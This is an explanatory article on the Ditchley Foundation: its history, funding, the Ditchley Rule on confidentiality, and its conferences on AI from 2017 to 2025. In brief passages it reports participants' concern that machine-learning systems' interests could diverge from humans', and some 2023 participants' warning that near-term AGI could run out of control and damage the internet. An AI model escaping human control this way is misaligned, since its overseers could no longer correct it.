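# The Ditchley Foundation's meetings on artificial intelligence, technology and governance

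## What the Ditchley Foundation is and how its meetings work

The Ditchley Foundation is a British charity that runs private conferences on public policy, most of them at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire. Politicians, officials, executives, scholars and journalists attend by invitation, on the understanding that they will not reveal who said what. The philanthropist Sir David Wills founded it in 1958 to bring Britain and the United States closer. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been part of its work for a decade, according to its announcement *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The principles are voluntary and grew out of a summit convened by King Charles III.

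### Founder, leaders and money

The Ditchley Foundation's *Our History* traces Wills's gift to memories of the Second World War and the dangers of the Cold War. According to *Ditchley Debates*, a 2012 Diplomat magazine feature based on an interview with the then director, Sir John Holmes, Wills believed that poor transatlantic cooperation before the war had allowed Hitler's rise. The house already had a transatlantic past, and Winston Churchill spent wartime weekends there when moonlight made his official country residence too easy a target for bombers. Ditchley's first conference took place in April 1962.

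The founding articles commit the charity to work, especially in education, for the common benefit of British subjects and American citizens. In the Ditchley Foundation's *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024* (2024), the trustees restate the aim as helping to sustain "peace, freedom and order through the renewal of democratic societies". Ditchley therefore acts as an institution of the democratic West rather than a neutral host, even when it brings opponents together, and this affects whom it invites.

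The trustees form a Council of Management, which appoints the director. Members of the foundation, called Governors, elect the trustees, though the chair generally picks the candidates on the existing trustees' advice, according to the same annual report. Ditchley's leaders have often come from government. Dame Karen Pierce, chair since 1 January 2026, was British ambassador in Washington until February 2025 and was the UK's special envoy to the Western Balkans when the Ditchley Foundation (2025) announced her appointment. James Arroyo, director since 2016, came from the diplomatic service, where his last post was director for data at the Foreign Office, according to biographical notes from the Institut Delors (2018). Most earlier directors had also been senior diplomats, though the first, Harry Hodson, was a former editor of the *Sunday Times*.

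Ditchley's money comes mainly from the Wills family's gifts and the investments bought with them. Wills's daughter Catherine left the foundation a legacy of about £75 million, which raised its income from £1.6 million in the year to March 2023 to £76.7 million the year after. The next year, income was £6.4 million and spending £4.6 million, according to register data in Open Charities' *The Ditchley Foundation*. Donations brought in just over £1 million in 2023-24, a little under a quarter of what Ditchley spent. The donors included the MacArthur and Lumina foundations, Deutsche Bank, General Motors and Microsoft, itself a large AI company. The trustees write that donors respect Ditchley's "resolute independence", and an endowment of this size makes that easier to believe. But the published list doesn't show how much each donor gave, so outsiders cannot tell how much Ditchley relies on any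 one company.

Ditchley's international network has grown in stages. American friends of Ditchley set up a sister foundation in 1964, and a Canadian one followed in 1981. The Ditchley Foundation's *Our Governance* describes how both recruit participants, pay for travel and help shape the programme. A German branch, the first outside the English-speaking world, opened in June 2023. In 2012 Holmes argued that it was no longer enough for the British and North Americans to talk to each other, and he wanted more attention to Asia. Progress has been uneven. The Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025) describes a gathering of leaders who still came predominantly from the United States and Europe.

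### A conference from start to finish

Ditchley held ten conferences and around 100 other sessions in 2023-24. According to the American Ditchley Foundation, a conference lasts three days and about 40 people usually attend. A speaker in a conversation transcribed by SayIt (2022) said that the smaller discussions involve eight to ten people and take place almost every day.

The director and a small team first choose a meeting's subject, with advice from the Programme Committee, a panel of volunteers that includes MPs, diplomats and academics. Staff then send out the terms of reference, a paper that sets the meeting's purpose and questions. The terms for the Ditchley Foundation's *Transforming democracy* (2024), a January 2024 conference on AI and democratic states, fill six pages. They open with a paragraph on the aim, cover the background at some length, and end with questions for three working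 groups. The background includes judgments as well as questions, for instance that complete reliance on the United States for advanced AI is "not necessarily a good outcome" for democratic states. Guests are free to dispute such premises, but the paper partly determines what they will argue about.

Nobody can apply to attend. According to the Ditchley Foundation, staff research possible guests and look for a mix of backgrounds and nationalities, while the Programme Committee suggests names and helps to pick chairs. By 2024 the foundation was also developing software to help choose the mix. Guests receive board and lodging in exchange for their time and expertise.

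According to the Ditchley Foundation's programme for *Transforming democracy*, guests arrived on Thursday in time for lunch. At two o'clock they heard a briefing intended to give everyone the same technical grounding. Two plenary sessions followed, then drinks and dinner. In each session, speakers made opening remarks, and then anyone who wanted to speak raised a nameplate. Some speakers joined by video.

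On Friday morning the participants split into their three groups for two sessions. After lunch each group's chair and rapporteur (the person who reports the discussion) presented the group's main points to everyone, taking about half an hour per group. A rapporteur for the whole conference then gave an overall view, including the questions on which people had not agreed. The director closed the conference at five. Half an hour later an invited online audience heard a briefing on the results, and the evening ended with a black-tie dinner.

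The Ditchley Foundation offers busy people time to think, and its meetings used to give them more of it. At *Intervention in Other States* (2019), the working groups had four and a half hours, compared with two hours and forty minutes in January 2024. Guests in 2019 also had a free afternoon to walk in the grounds or take a minibus to Oxford.

After a conference, Ditchley has traditionally published a Director's note, an unattributed summary that the participants do not agree in advance. The Ditchley Foundation's *The US and Europe* (2016), on a meeting held on Long Island, ends with a warning that it reflects the director's personal impressions and commits no participant. It also disclaims any search for a lowest common denominator. When a note reports a consensus, the reader is therefore relying on the director's judgment that one existed.

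The notes vary in form. In 2019 the programme referred to "the Note" that the director would produce. By January 2024 the phrase was "any Note", and the Ditchley Foundation's event page for *Transforming democracy* has a one-paragraph summary. The Foundation also does not always name participants. The 2016 note ends with a list of them by country, with their posts and former offices, but the January 2024 event page mentions only "thought leaders from business, government, technology, and academia".

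### The Ditchley Rule

The conference programme opens with the Ditchley Rule. Under the January 2024 wording, "all contributions are unattributable and interventions are made in strict confidence", including exchanges outside the formal sessions. Participants may later draw on the substance of the discussion, but they may not "under any circumstances" reveal to anyone outside the conference who said what. They take part in a personal capacity, not as spokespeople for a country or institution, and nobody records the discussion. The Ditchley Foundation's *Climate* (2025) repeats the confidentiality terms almost word for word for a conference in October 2025.

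The better-known model is the rule of Chatham House, a policy institute in London. Under it participants are "free to use the information received", but they may reveal neither the identity nor the affiliation of a speaker, "nor that of any other participant". The 2016 Director's note calls Ditchley's version "like Chatham House but fiercer". Its tone is fiercer, and it expressly covers conversations at dinner and in the garden. But Chatham House's rule is stricter on one point, because it also protects the identity of participants who never spoke. Ditchley's rule bars linking a remark to a person, but its text does not ban revealing who attended, so the foundation could print the 2016 list without breaking it.

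Speakers can waive their anonymity, as Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the economist Larry Summers did in 2016 when they let the director name them. The rule printed in the programmes includes no penalty for a breach, so people presumably follow it because they hope to be invited again. Chatham House usually holds its own events on the record and invokes confidentiality occasionally, while Ditchley conferences are confidential throughout.

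### Does the label "Track II" fit?

Track II diplomacy means unofficial talks on public policy among people who may be close to governments but do not speak for them. Its classic use is to let adversaries explore ideas that their governments cannot yet discuss openly. Ditchley's conferences meet the formal definition because everyone attends in a personal capacity.

In practice, the line between official and unofficial meetings is unclear. The participants in 2016 included Kosovo's serving foreign minister, the head of policy planning at the German foreign ministry and an assistant secretary general of NATO. A minister may speak in a personal capacity, but the other participants know he still holds office. Diplomats often call meetings that mix officials and non-officials "Track 1.5". Occasionally a government is a partner in the event itself, which makes it hard to call the meeting fully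 unofficial. In April 2023, Ditchley worked with the US National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and security policy for the president, on a meeting about capital controls on investment in Chinese technology.

Most Ditchley conferences are talks among allies, with a few guests from elsewhere. The Ditchley Foundation's *Western Relations with the People's Republic of China* (1993) is written from a Western viewpoint, as its title indicates. In 2016 the director conceded that the debate on China had been "a discussion about China rather than a conversation with it". People from rival states do attend. A Russian academic was at that meeting, and the Chinese scholar Shen Dingli introduced a session in 2019. The director in 2016 wanted more such guests. The conferences ordinarily help friendly governments, companies and experts compare their views, and the presence of one or two guests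 from rival states does not make them negotiations.

Ditchley also hosts talks between rivals, which are a smaller and separate part of its work. The foundation's history mentions conversations between white and black South Africans but gives no date. In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Ditchley hosted experts, notably from the United States and China, for a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series for Chinese and Western scientists. The Ditchley Foundation's *Our Mission* also lists "small backchannel talks with key people" among its events. The term Track II fits meetings like these well but applies only loosely to the monthly conferences.

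### The argument over confidentiality

Private meetings are meant to let people speak candidly. A minister who publicly doubts her own government's policy will attract press coverage, and an executive who publicly admits that a product worries him may be warned by his lawyers. The Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *A Decade of Collaboration between SNF and Chatham House* argues that non-attribution lets participants contribute as individuals rather than as official representatives. Non-attribution should also make it easier to concede an argument, since nobody can later quote participants on a position they gave up.

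It is hard to tell how well this works, because nobody can compare what guests said at Ditchley with what they would have said in public. The annual report prints warm tributes from participants, but the foundation selected them. The notes themselves are better evidence. The 2016 note concludes that Germany has to be "less German on economics" and describes European forces that would quickly run out of precision munitions. Officials from the countries concerned would have found it hard to sign a joint statement in those terms.

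Ditchley's meetings can be criticized because the people who choose the subject also choose the guests, and a skewed choice can produce agreement that would not hold in a broader meeting. The Ditchley Foundation's *AI and creative destruction* (2023), on a conference in February of that year, openly describes a group "deeply vested in generative AI", with start-ups and large technology companies alongside scientists, investors and government. But because speakers are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether a given forecast came from a scientist or from someone with a financial interest in the outcome.

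Ditchley's influence is even harder to trace. The foundation says it has influence mainly through people, and its staff share conclusions with ministers, civil servants and journalists, partly through direct briefings. An idea that reaches government policy this way is not identified as coming from Ditchley. Holmes said in 2012 that he did not think anyone could measure the foundation's impact scientifically, and the trustees wrote in 2024 that the benefits are often difficult to quantify. Outsiders can therefore neither confirm Ditchley's claims of influence nor dismiss the suspicion that it has too much. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration*, an article about the 2023 government summit and not about Ditchley, raises the democratic version of this objection, that AI governance must not become a top-down process controlled by technocratic elites.

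Ditchley can answer some of this criticism. It publishes outcomes, aims to find talent "from all quarters", and takes on more than 50 interns a year from a range of universities and countries. More than 600 people attended its online briefings in 2023-24, though these too were for an invited audience. The 2016 note also concedes that arguments about foreign policy matter too much to be left to "elite settings", including Ditchley's own conferences. These efforts let more people in but don't make the influence any easier to trace. Publishing a list of participants with every summary would help, and the Ditchley Rule as written permits it, but this could deter guests who come only because nobody outside will know.

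## Machine learning, the state and democracy: conferences before ChatGPT

When the Ditchley Foundation published the Dumfries House Principles in December 2026, it said it had worked on AI for a decade, which is roughly right. It held its first conference devoted to AI in December 2017, but the subject had come up at several meetings in the previous two years. From then until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Ditchley mostly discussed AI as part of a larger subject, such as genetics, national competitiveness or the health of democracy.

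### The first meetings

Ditchley's interest in machines that do mental work dates back to at least July 1965, when it brought together British and American industrialists, trade unionists, officials and economists to discuss automation. The director defined this as processes that "replace or extend the operation of human intellect, memory, judgement or decision". According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Anglo-American Conference on the Social and Economic Consequences of Automation* (1965), some speakers wanted to imagine a fully automated world, but the conference chose to look only about ten years ahead because the director thought techniques would spread at very different speeds.

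AI returned to the agenda half a century later. At a conference on the digital economy in December 2015, participants asked whether people risked losing control of their lives to machine-generated data and AI (Ditchley Foundation, 2015). *Ditchley in Context*, which Griniute wrote as an Oxford undergraduate, reviews the foundation's technology conferences, including two from late 2016. In November participants asked whether a single global internet would survive until 2025. In December, exactly ten years before the Dumfries House Principles, they discussed how AI and other technologies would change manufacturing and its jobs. The investor Peter Thiel chaired another meeting, in March 2017, on what Donald Trump, Brexit and the technological revolution meant for the West.

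The computer scientist Sir Nigel Shadbolt chaired the first full AI conference, on 8 to 10 December 2017. Its subject was how to make sure that machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules, would serve an open society. According to Griniute, participants were deeply uncertain about AI's effects but had little doubt that it would help to shape humanity's future. They worried about "AI nationalism", in which states treat AI as a source of national power. Small countries would be at a disadvantage because they have smaller markets and less data. Sharing data across borders might help, but would weaken privacy. Participants also discussed a "digital Geneva convention" to limit AI in warfare, and left open whether AI would concentrate power or spread it.

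Ditchley returned to the military question at conferences on deterrence in December 2018 and September 2019. The Ditchley Foundation's *Recent News* also lists two workshops on machine learning and strategic stability in autumn 2019, with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank.

### Genetics and machine learning, February 2019

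The conference of 7 to 9 February 2019 was about what checklist society and the state should have as machine learning and genetic engineering "blast off". Stephen Hsu, a physicist who attended, posted the invitation's description of the subject in *Ditchley Foundation Conference* (2019). Ditchley's staff suggested in the description that robotics had made large-scale gene editing possible and that quantum computing might speed up machine learning further.

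The guests included geneticists, bioethicists, a theologian, a retired general, a Conservative MP and a research head from the AI company DeepMind. Many investors and founders of biotechnology companies also attended. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *The intersection of machine learning and genetic engineering* (2019), embryo selection dominated the discussion because it was already happening.

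The conference opened with an account of genomic prediction, which uses data from large populations to estimate a person's risk of a disease from many genetic variants. Clinics can apply the same method to embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and parents can then choose among them. The most contentious claim was that this could extend to intelligence. Hsu had founded the company Genomic Prediction, and other guests had commercial interests in the field, but the Director's note, as usual, doesn't attribute the claim to anyone.

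Participants objected that the predictive models did not yet work for people of African heritage, and that there were too few doctors and genetic counsellors to help patients understand the results. Some wondered whether governments would one day redistribute "genetic power" as they redistribute wealth, by offering some couples extra embryos to choose from. Others asked what would happen if parents selected children for today's environment and the environment then changed. Participants also predicted that a company that refused to report non-medical traits would lose customers to competitors in more permissive countries. That prediction has held up. In 2025 the American start-up Nucleus Genomics began selling embryo reports that included predicted IQ.

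Participants spent less time on machine learning itself, but their discussion of it remains relevant. A trained system works out its own rules, so it may react to signals that its designers did not anticipate and cannot detect. Its answer can then be right by its own logic but wrong in human terms. In such cases, the director wrote, "the interests of humans and computers could diverge". Researchers now call a version of this worry the alignment problem, the problem of how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

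The guests disagreed about regulation. Some wanted a precautionary approach to biological research with a high potential for misuse, which would require funders, scientists and publishers to show that there was no danger. Others feared that rules would hold back innovation, and pointed out that IVF had once alarmed people too. Guests repeatedly called for public debate, but it wasn't clear whether they wanted to consult the public or to prepare it for decisions already made.

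The director listed ideas that were "not consensus", including international rules set through bodies such as the G20, a system of alerts for research that becomes a security risk, and a competition for speculative fiction about the technology's effects.

### Data-led science

During the same conference, 14 people met for two hours to discuss a narrower subject, which they called empirical computing. James Field, founder of the London protein company LabGenius, chaired the discussion. Cukier (2020), an editor at *The Economist* and one of the organisers, wrote it up in *AI and Scientific Discovery*.

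A scientist traditionally forms a hypothesis from existing knowledge and then tests it. In empirical computing, an automated laboratory runs a large batch of experiments with few prior assumptions. An algorithm analyses the results and proposes variations on whatever worked, the laboratory tests those, and the cycle repeats. According to Cukier, some companies ran millions of experiments a week, while a graduate student a little over ten years earlier might have managed a dozen. Failed experiments are useful too, because they show researchers which routes to avoid.

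One participant said the aim was to remove "any assumption of prior human knowledge". Another thought the real breakthrough would come from combining the two approaches, with biologists helping the software to find the right concepts. Participants also disagreed about whether society could accept a drug that has been shown to work, but by a mechanism too complex for anyone to understand. One who was inclined to think it could noted that regulators already accept very simplified accounts of how aspirin and statins work. A more worried guest replied that a test measures performance in one respect at one time, so without understanding the mechanism nobody knows how a product will behave after release.

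Cukier sided with the enthusiasts and wrote that "the method works". His examples were companies with an interest in saying so, and one of them, the materials company Zymergen, filed for bankruptcy in 2023. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is much better evidence that machine learning can transform biology, and its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and its designers built biological knowledge into it. Its success therefore supports the participant who argued for combining the approaches. Cukier was right that American patent law required a human inventor and that this would be challenged in court. American and British courts have since refused to recognise an AI system as an inventor.

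### A constitutional convention for technology, February 2020

From 20 to 22 February 2020, Ditchley held a conference on how democracies could stay competitive and true to their values during the technological revolution. Julie Brill, a Microsoft vice-president and former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, chaired it. The guests included Google's Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer, the British minister for digital policy and a senior Canadian official. Ditchley also invited a trade union official and a campaigner from the climate group Extinction Rebellion, making the group broader than in 2019.

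The main disagreement was about whether countries should compete or cooperate. The Ditchley Foundation's *Technology, society and the state* (2020) reports that someone compared Britain to an agrarian economy commenting on another country's industrial revolution. On this view, a country without large technology companies can only lobby the countries that have them, so Britain should become "a landlord not a tenant" and protect promising firms from early takeover. Others replied that national competition was a poor way to deal with climate change, disease or inequality, and that it would split technology into separate, closed systems. Within the British state, the Treasury preferred to leave matters to the market, while security officials wanted certain technologies to stay in national ownership.

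Participants agreed that governments cannot keep up with technology and shouldn't try, and that they should write flexible rules of general application instead. But participants also thought that officials' lack of technical knowledge was a major obstacle to writing good rules.

One participant said the discussion felt like the early days of a constitutional convention, and the group wondered whether technology needed one. Delegates would settle the institutions and principles first, and governments would deal with particular products later. The director wrote that the difficulty would be "determining who would be the delegates" whose conclusions the public would accept.

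This is a serious difficulty. State legislatures chose the delegates to the American convention of 1787, and state conventions then voted on the text. Technology that crosses borders has no equivalent electorate. Politicians have a mandate, but the participants doubted that governments understood the subject. Engineers and executives understand it better, but they are unelected and their employers have a great deal at stake. Even if a group like Ditchley's drafted principles, someone else would have to approve them.

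The director also picked out two trends. One was the change in scientific method that Cukier described, which the director called potentially profound but at an early stage. The other was the success of open systems, which let outsiders build on a company's product or share its code. The examples were iPhone apps and Microsoft's use of GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software. Apple decides which outside apps it will sell, whereas anyone may copy and change open-source software. This difference later mattered for AI. OpenAI let other companies pay to build on its leading models but kept the models private, while Meta and others released models for people to download.

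### Silicon Valley and Taiwan, February 2022

On 9 February 2022, two of Ditchley's staff spoke by video with Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese minister known for using technology to involve citizens in government. They told Tang that the foundation produces few reports and has a loose community of about 10,000 people. One said that Ditchley, "perhaps surprisingly to some", had strong connections in Silicon Valley. He attributed these connections to its director, James Arroyo, who had brought in technology companies while at the Foreign Office, including the American data-analysis company Palantir.

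Ditchley's work on technology predates Arroyo, but it grew considerably after he became director in 2016. Griniute lists four technology conferences from 2012 to 2015 and ten from 2016 to 2019. By 2022 the programme included a project on how democratic countries could share data, particularly on health. The Silicon Valley connections help explain how Ditchley attracts senior technologists, but they also mean that the companies it discusses are well represented at its meetings.

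Tang described a way of involving the public that avoids part of the problem with delegates. In Taiwan, an online petition with 5,000 supporters can lead to a meeting at which officials and citizens define a problem together. Taiwan had held more than 100 of these meetings. They don't make decisions, so members of parliament have little reason to see them as rivals. Tang thought citizens' assemblies in the West faced a harder test because people expect them to do the work of experts or elected politicians. People who only help set an agenda need less of a mandate than people who write a constitution, though someone else must still make the decision.

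### Techno-democracy and exponential change

Later that month Ditchley held a conference on how democracies could adopt AI quickly enough to strengthen their competitiveness and their values. The Ditchley Foundation's *Techno-Democracy* (2022) is a short summary of a debrief on 25 February. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Past Events*, every conference report includes a list of participants, but *Techno-Democracy* neither lists nor describes them.

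The central argument was that governments and industries are set up for linear change and handle exponential change badly. A technology that starts at a level of one and gains one unit a year reaches six after five years. If it doubles every year instead, it reaches 32, and more than half of that growth comes in the final year. A government that spends several years consulting and legislating can cope with the first technology, but the second will have changed beyond recognition by the time the law is passed. Participants added that rapid change produces "emergent properties", effects that nobody can identify until they appear, so a government cannot prepare for a specific problem.

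The argument is plausible, but the summary doesn't specify what was growing exponentially. The computing power companies use to train AI can double repeatedly without doubling the harm or the economic benefit. Institutions can also move fast sometimes. Tang had told Ditchley's staff that when South Korea published data on pharmacies' mask supplies in March 2020, a developer in Taiwan who knew no Korean could reuse software made for Taiwan a month earlier. Tang credited the shared emergency and the open data standards both countries already had.

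The participants drew a similar distinction between normal speed and "crisis speed", and thought governments lacked the structures for the latter. One suggestion was a digitally enforced pause during a crisis, perhaps with large technology companies playing a role across borders. The summary does not say what would stop or who could order it. Giving companies this power would also be hard to reconcile with the concern about democracy that had prompted the meeting.

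Participants also disagreed about whether authoritarian states would cope better than democracies. One gave a "powerful warning" that free speech amplifies division in democracies, while China can restrain both speech and capital. Others asked whether an all-powerful state was the greater danger. More modest proposals included investing in science outside universities and getting government, companies and academics to cooperate. Participants cited British nuclear security as an example of good regulation.

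### What the meetings missed

None of the three meetings' summaries mentions large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early model that wrote fairly fluent text, on 14 February 2019, five days after the genetics conference ended. Its much more capable successor, GPT-3, followed a few months after the 2020 conference, and businesses had been using it for more than a year by February 2022. The Ditchley Foundation acknowledged in 2023 that AI had "suddenly" seemed to work after years of complaints that it didn't.

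The participants mostly thought of AI as a set of specialised tools that needed specialised data, such as genomes or medical records. They therefore talked a lot about access to data, and in 2020 particularly about the records of Britain's National Health Service. The companies that built language models took much of their training text from the public internet, and chips and computing power became a more pressing constraint. The participants were right that smaller countries would struggle to compete, but they mostly overlooked the need for chips and computing power, which was one of the main reasons. The worry about depending on technology that others own has lasted. The Ditchley Foundation's *Digital sovereignty for middle powers* (2026) outlines a conference on how middle powers can act independently when they rely on AI and cloud services.

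The 2022 group came closest to anticipating the surprise of ChatGPT. Nine months before its release, the group warned that problems would arrive before anyone could identify them. But the warning could have applied to almost any unexpected technology, and it gave governments little idea of what to prepare for.

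## Conferences after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

Less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ditchley held a conference on the technology behind it. It held two more conferences on AI in early 2024 and another in early 2025. Ditchley published a long Director's note and a list of participants for the first meeting, and a similar summary for the one on work and education. The event pages for the other two have only one paragraph each, so the terms of reference show what participants were asked to discuss, but there is much less about what they concluded.

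### Foundation models and the economy, February 2023

At the conference "AI and creative destruction" on 23 and 24 February 2023, participants discussed how foundation models would affect society, the economy and governments. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data and used for many purposes. "Creative destruction" is the economist Joseph Schumpeter's phrase for the way new industries destroy old ones.

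The meeting began with demonstrations. One was of a South Korean service that telephones elderly people to check on their welfare. It had records of its earlier calls, so it could ask a woman whether she still had stomach pain. Many listeners found this uncanny.

Participants expected foundation models to change economies mainly because one model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, summarising legal cases and writing code. Because a model can write code, it can also connect to the older software and databases that companies already use. A worker could then ask for a result in ordinary language, and the model would carry out the steps. Chatbots are also cheap to introduce in offices, and participants thought the models would soon improve from the level of an average student in most exams to that of an outstanding one.

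On this view, AI would first replace jobs producing standard text or simple graphics, which companies often outsource to developing countries. Most other workers would keep their jobs but lose some of their tasks. The director therefore listed a proposal to map how much of each role AI could take over and to plan retraining where the share was high.

The forecast about exams came true less than three weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. Its predecessor had scored around the bottom tenth. The economic forecast is harder to judge. Participants also expected the models to keep making unexpected mistakes and producing confident justifications for them, and workers save much less time if they have to check all of a model's output.

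These mistakes were part of a larger worry about control. Participants described a language model as "grown rather than written", meaning that even its developers cannot fully audit it or predict what it will be able to do. Some thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, might be zero to three years away, and warned that it could run out of control and damage the internet. Other scientists were less alarmed, and the group kept returning to the argument. By February 2026, when the three years ended, AI agents were completing long software projects with little help, which makes the short forecasts look less far-fetched than they did at the time. But people still disagreed about what counts as AGI, and no system had caused the damage that some participants feared.

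Participants were also divided over regulation. Some thought governments could adapt existing law by looking at each use of the technology. They reasoned that copyright law applies if a model's output is a collection of other people's material, and that the company that made the model could be liable for falsehoods in the output if it is a new product. Others considered existing law wholly inadequate. A few concluded that, since nobody could yet regulate generative AI effectively, slowing it down was the only responsible step, though "no one really expected that to happen". A month later thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company paused.

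A rival group wanted to give every country, company and person an open-source AI agent. The two sides disagreed about the main danger. Spreading the technology helps prevent a few companies from holding too much power, but it makes misuse a greater danger because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

The director's list of ideas, which he again described as "not consensus", included:

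- government-controlled laboratories for the riskiest research
- a legal duty on companies to disclose safety information
- liability for developers, to encourage testing
- national access to the large clusters of chips that train leading models
- rapid education for politicians and officials.

Governments have taken up some of these proposals. Britain set up a taskforce in 2023 that became the AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models. An international network of such institutes followed in November 2024. According to the UK government, members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The European Union and California now require some safety disclosures. Governments have not taken up the boldest proposal, for government laboratories, and private companies still do nearly all the most advanced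 development. Many other people were calling for testing and disclosure in 2023, and there is no sign that Ditchley's conference was decisive.

### Democratic states and AI, January 2024

The January 2024 conference was about how democracies could use AI to compete abroad without weakening themselves at home. In the terms of reference, the Ditchley Foundation's staff wrote that countries would probably have to choose between relying heavily on a superpower, which was the fastest route, and investing boldly in their own AI. The second route was difficult because chips and skilled people were scarce, American platforms held most of the data, and investors outside the United States struggled to provide enough capital. Open-source models might let countries bypass American companies, but the staff asked whether such models would make safety problems worse.

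Staff compared this dependence with US allies' dependence on American nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful but understates the problem. The nuclear guarantee is a commitment between governments, while access to AI usually depends on a contract with a company, which can change its prices or terms.

Three working groups covered the state as protector, as manager of the economy and as a democracy. Policing raised the hardest questions about rights. Image-recognition software can help police find abused children, but unrestrained use would damage public trust, and staff saw little evidence that judges or the law could keep up. They asked whether licensing, technical standards and independent auditors could protect people while public services adopted AI, and how citizens could understand and control their dealings with a state that used it. Guests in 2023 had asked whether people have a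 right to have a human make decisions about them.

Participants at Ditchley's next conference mentioned the British Post Office scandal, which shows why such protections matter. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran local branches, using evidence from faulty accounting software, and the courts presumed that the computer was working properly. The accused had the right to a trial and an appeal, but these rights were of little use when they could not examine the system. AI could make the problem worse because even its developers often cannot explain a particular result.

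According to the Ditchley Foundation, the participants wanted to use AI to improve services such as healthcare while managing risks such as disinformation. They saw a tension between regulation and the "frontier mindset" that innovation requires, and concluded that AI could help democracy but would not "fix" it. The foundation's published paragraph doesn't mention the choice between dependence and national investment, so outsiders cannot tell which the participants preferred.

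### Work and education, February 2024

A month later Ditchley brought together people from education, government and business to discuss what AI would do to work and how education should respond. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *The impact of AI on work and education* (2024), they agreed that AI would probably change economies fundamentally and that nobody was collecting enough information about it. Overall they were more optimistic than pessimistic, particularly about the long term.

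Participants disagreed about how quickly AI would spread. Electricity took 30 to 40 years to spread fully, partly because companies had to reorganise around it, whereas a language model needs only a web browser. These points are compatible, since an employee can start using a chatbot today while the employer takes years to redesign the work. Participants also listed things that might slow progress, including regulation, a shortage of chips and the cost of training. They had heard that GPT-4 cost $100 million and that its successor would cost $2.5 billion.

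Another dispute was about demand for human work. Some participants firmly believed that parents would still want human teachers and that people would prefer care homes and cafés with human staff. The summary cautioned that such assumptions might erode "even, in fact, by next week". Participants also disagreed about who would gain. Some stressed the power of seven large American technology companies, while others argued that consumers eventually get most of the benefits of new technology.

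Some employers were considering large cuts in graduate recruitment. A company that cuts its intake saves money immediately but may lack experienced staff in ten years. If every company expects to hire experienced people from its competitors, none has much reason to train its own. Participants therefore thought the state might have to intervene, for instance with tax relief for training like the relief companies get for buying machinery. They pointed to British coal-mining towns, where unemployment lasted for generations, as a warning against leaving a transition to the market.

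Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, reported in August 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The fall is consistent with what the conference heard, though other economists doubt that AI explains much of it. Another forecast, that 60% of work would have "incorporated elements of AI by 2025", is too vague to test. The US Census Bureau found in mid-2025 that about one firm in ten used AI to produce goods or services, but many more employees were using chatbots themselves.

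Participants suggested that teachers could save time by using approved AI tools for lesson planning and marking, and that children should learn how AI works and how social media companies make money. Schools now give all pupils roughly the same time on a subject and accept that some will learn less. Personalised software could instead give each pupil enough time to master the material before moving on. But private schools could buy better systems, which would widen the gap between the strongest and weakest pupils. Participants also valued schools as places where children from different backgrounds meet, which a personal tutor at home cannot replace.

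The conference's main recommendations were to gather evidence on how organisations are responding to AI, encourage businesses to share data on its effects, and raise public awareness. These are modest compared with the changes participants expected, but sensible for people who didn't know which jobs would go. Companies have partly followed the second recommendation. In February 2025, Anthropic began publishing figures on how people use its models for work. But such figures come from the AI supplier and give little evidence of whether employers then hired fewer people.

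### National security, February to March 2025

From 27 February to 1 March 2025, leaders from national security and technology discussed what AI meant for defence, intelligence and the resilience of society at a Ditchley Foundation conference. In the programme, the plenary sessions covered threats and how to build capabilities, and the working groups covered infrastructure, deterrence and social cohesion.

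In the terms of reference, the Ditchley Foundation gave an example of how AI could affect deterrence. Using daily images from the satellite company Planet, analysts trained software to recognise a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, then traced it back to its launch site in China and identified others launched from there. Similar methods might one day find missile launchers or submarines. A country that relies on hiding its nuclear weapons could then fear losing them in a first strike, and might be tempted to use them early in a crisis.

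Staff also asked whether AI would favour attackers. A criminal or hostile state can accept an unreliable system's failures, but a power company or an army has to be more careful because a mistake by its own defensive AI could shut down the network it protects. Another question was whether AI needed something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with international inspectors. The analogy is obviously weak in one respect, because inspectors can measure uranium, while anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. Large data centres are easier to find, and inspectors might be able to count those instead.

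The Ditchley Foundation reports that almost all participants agreed that AI would be transformative and was developing faster than they had expected. They thought governments understood this intellectually but had not acted on it. They were particularly concerned about biological and chemical weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do so, but the precaution suggests that the concern was reasonable.

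The main recommendation was for leaders to take part in realistic crisis exercises. Officials may do nothing after reading that AI could disable a power grid, but after a day spent handling a simulated attack they will know which decisions nobody had the authority to make. However, organisers can only rehearse a crisis they have thought of, and the 2022 conference on techno-democracy had warned that the worst problems might be unforeseeable.

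Ditchley's staff had also asked whether the United States and its companies would remain willing to share AI with allies. The question became more pressing on the second day of the conference, when President Trump and his vice-president publicly berated Ukraine's president at the White House, and more so days later, when the United States suspended intelligence-sharing with Ukraine for about a week.

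### Who came and who was missing

Ditchley published the guests' names for two of the four conferences. The table sorts these guests by the first post Ditchley listed for each. Several had more than one post, so the boundaries between categories are approximate.

| Sector | February 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 17 | 16 |
| Universities, schools and research | 11 | 6 |
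| Government and politics | 7 | 6 |
| Charities, think tanks and international bodies | 4 | 4 |
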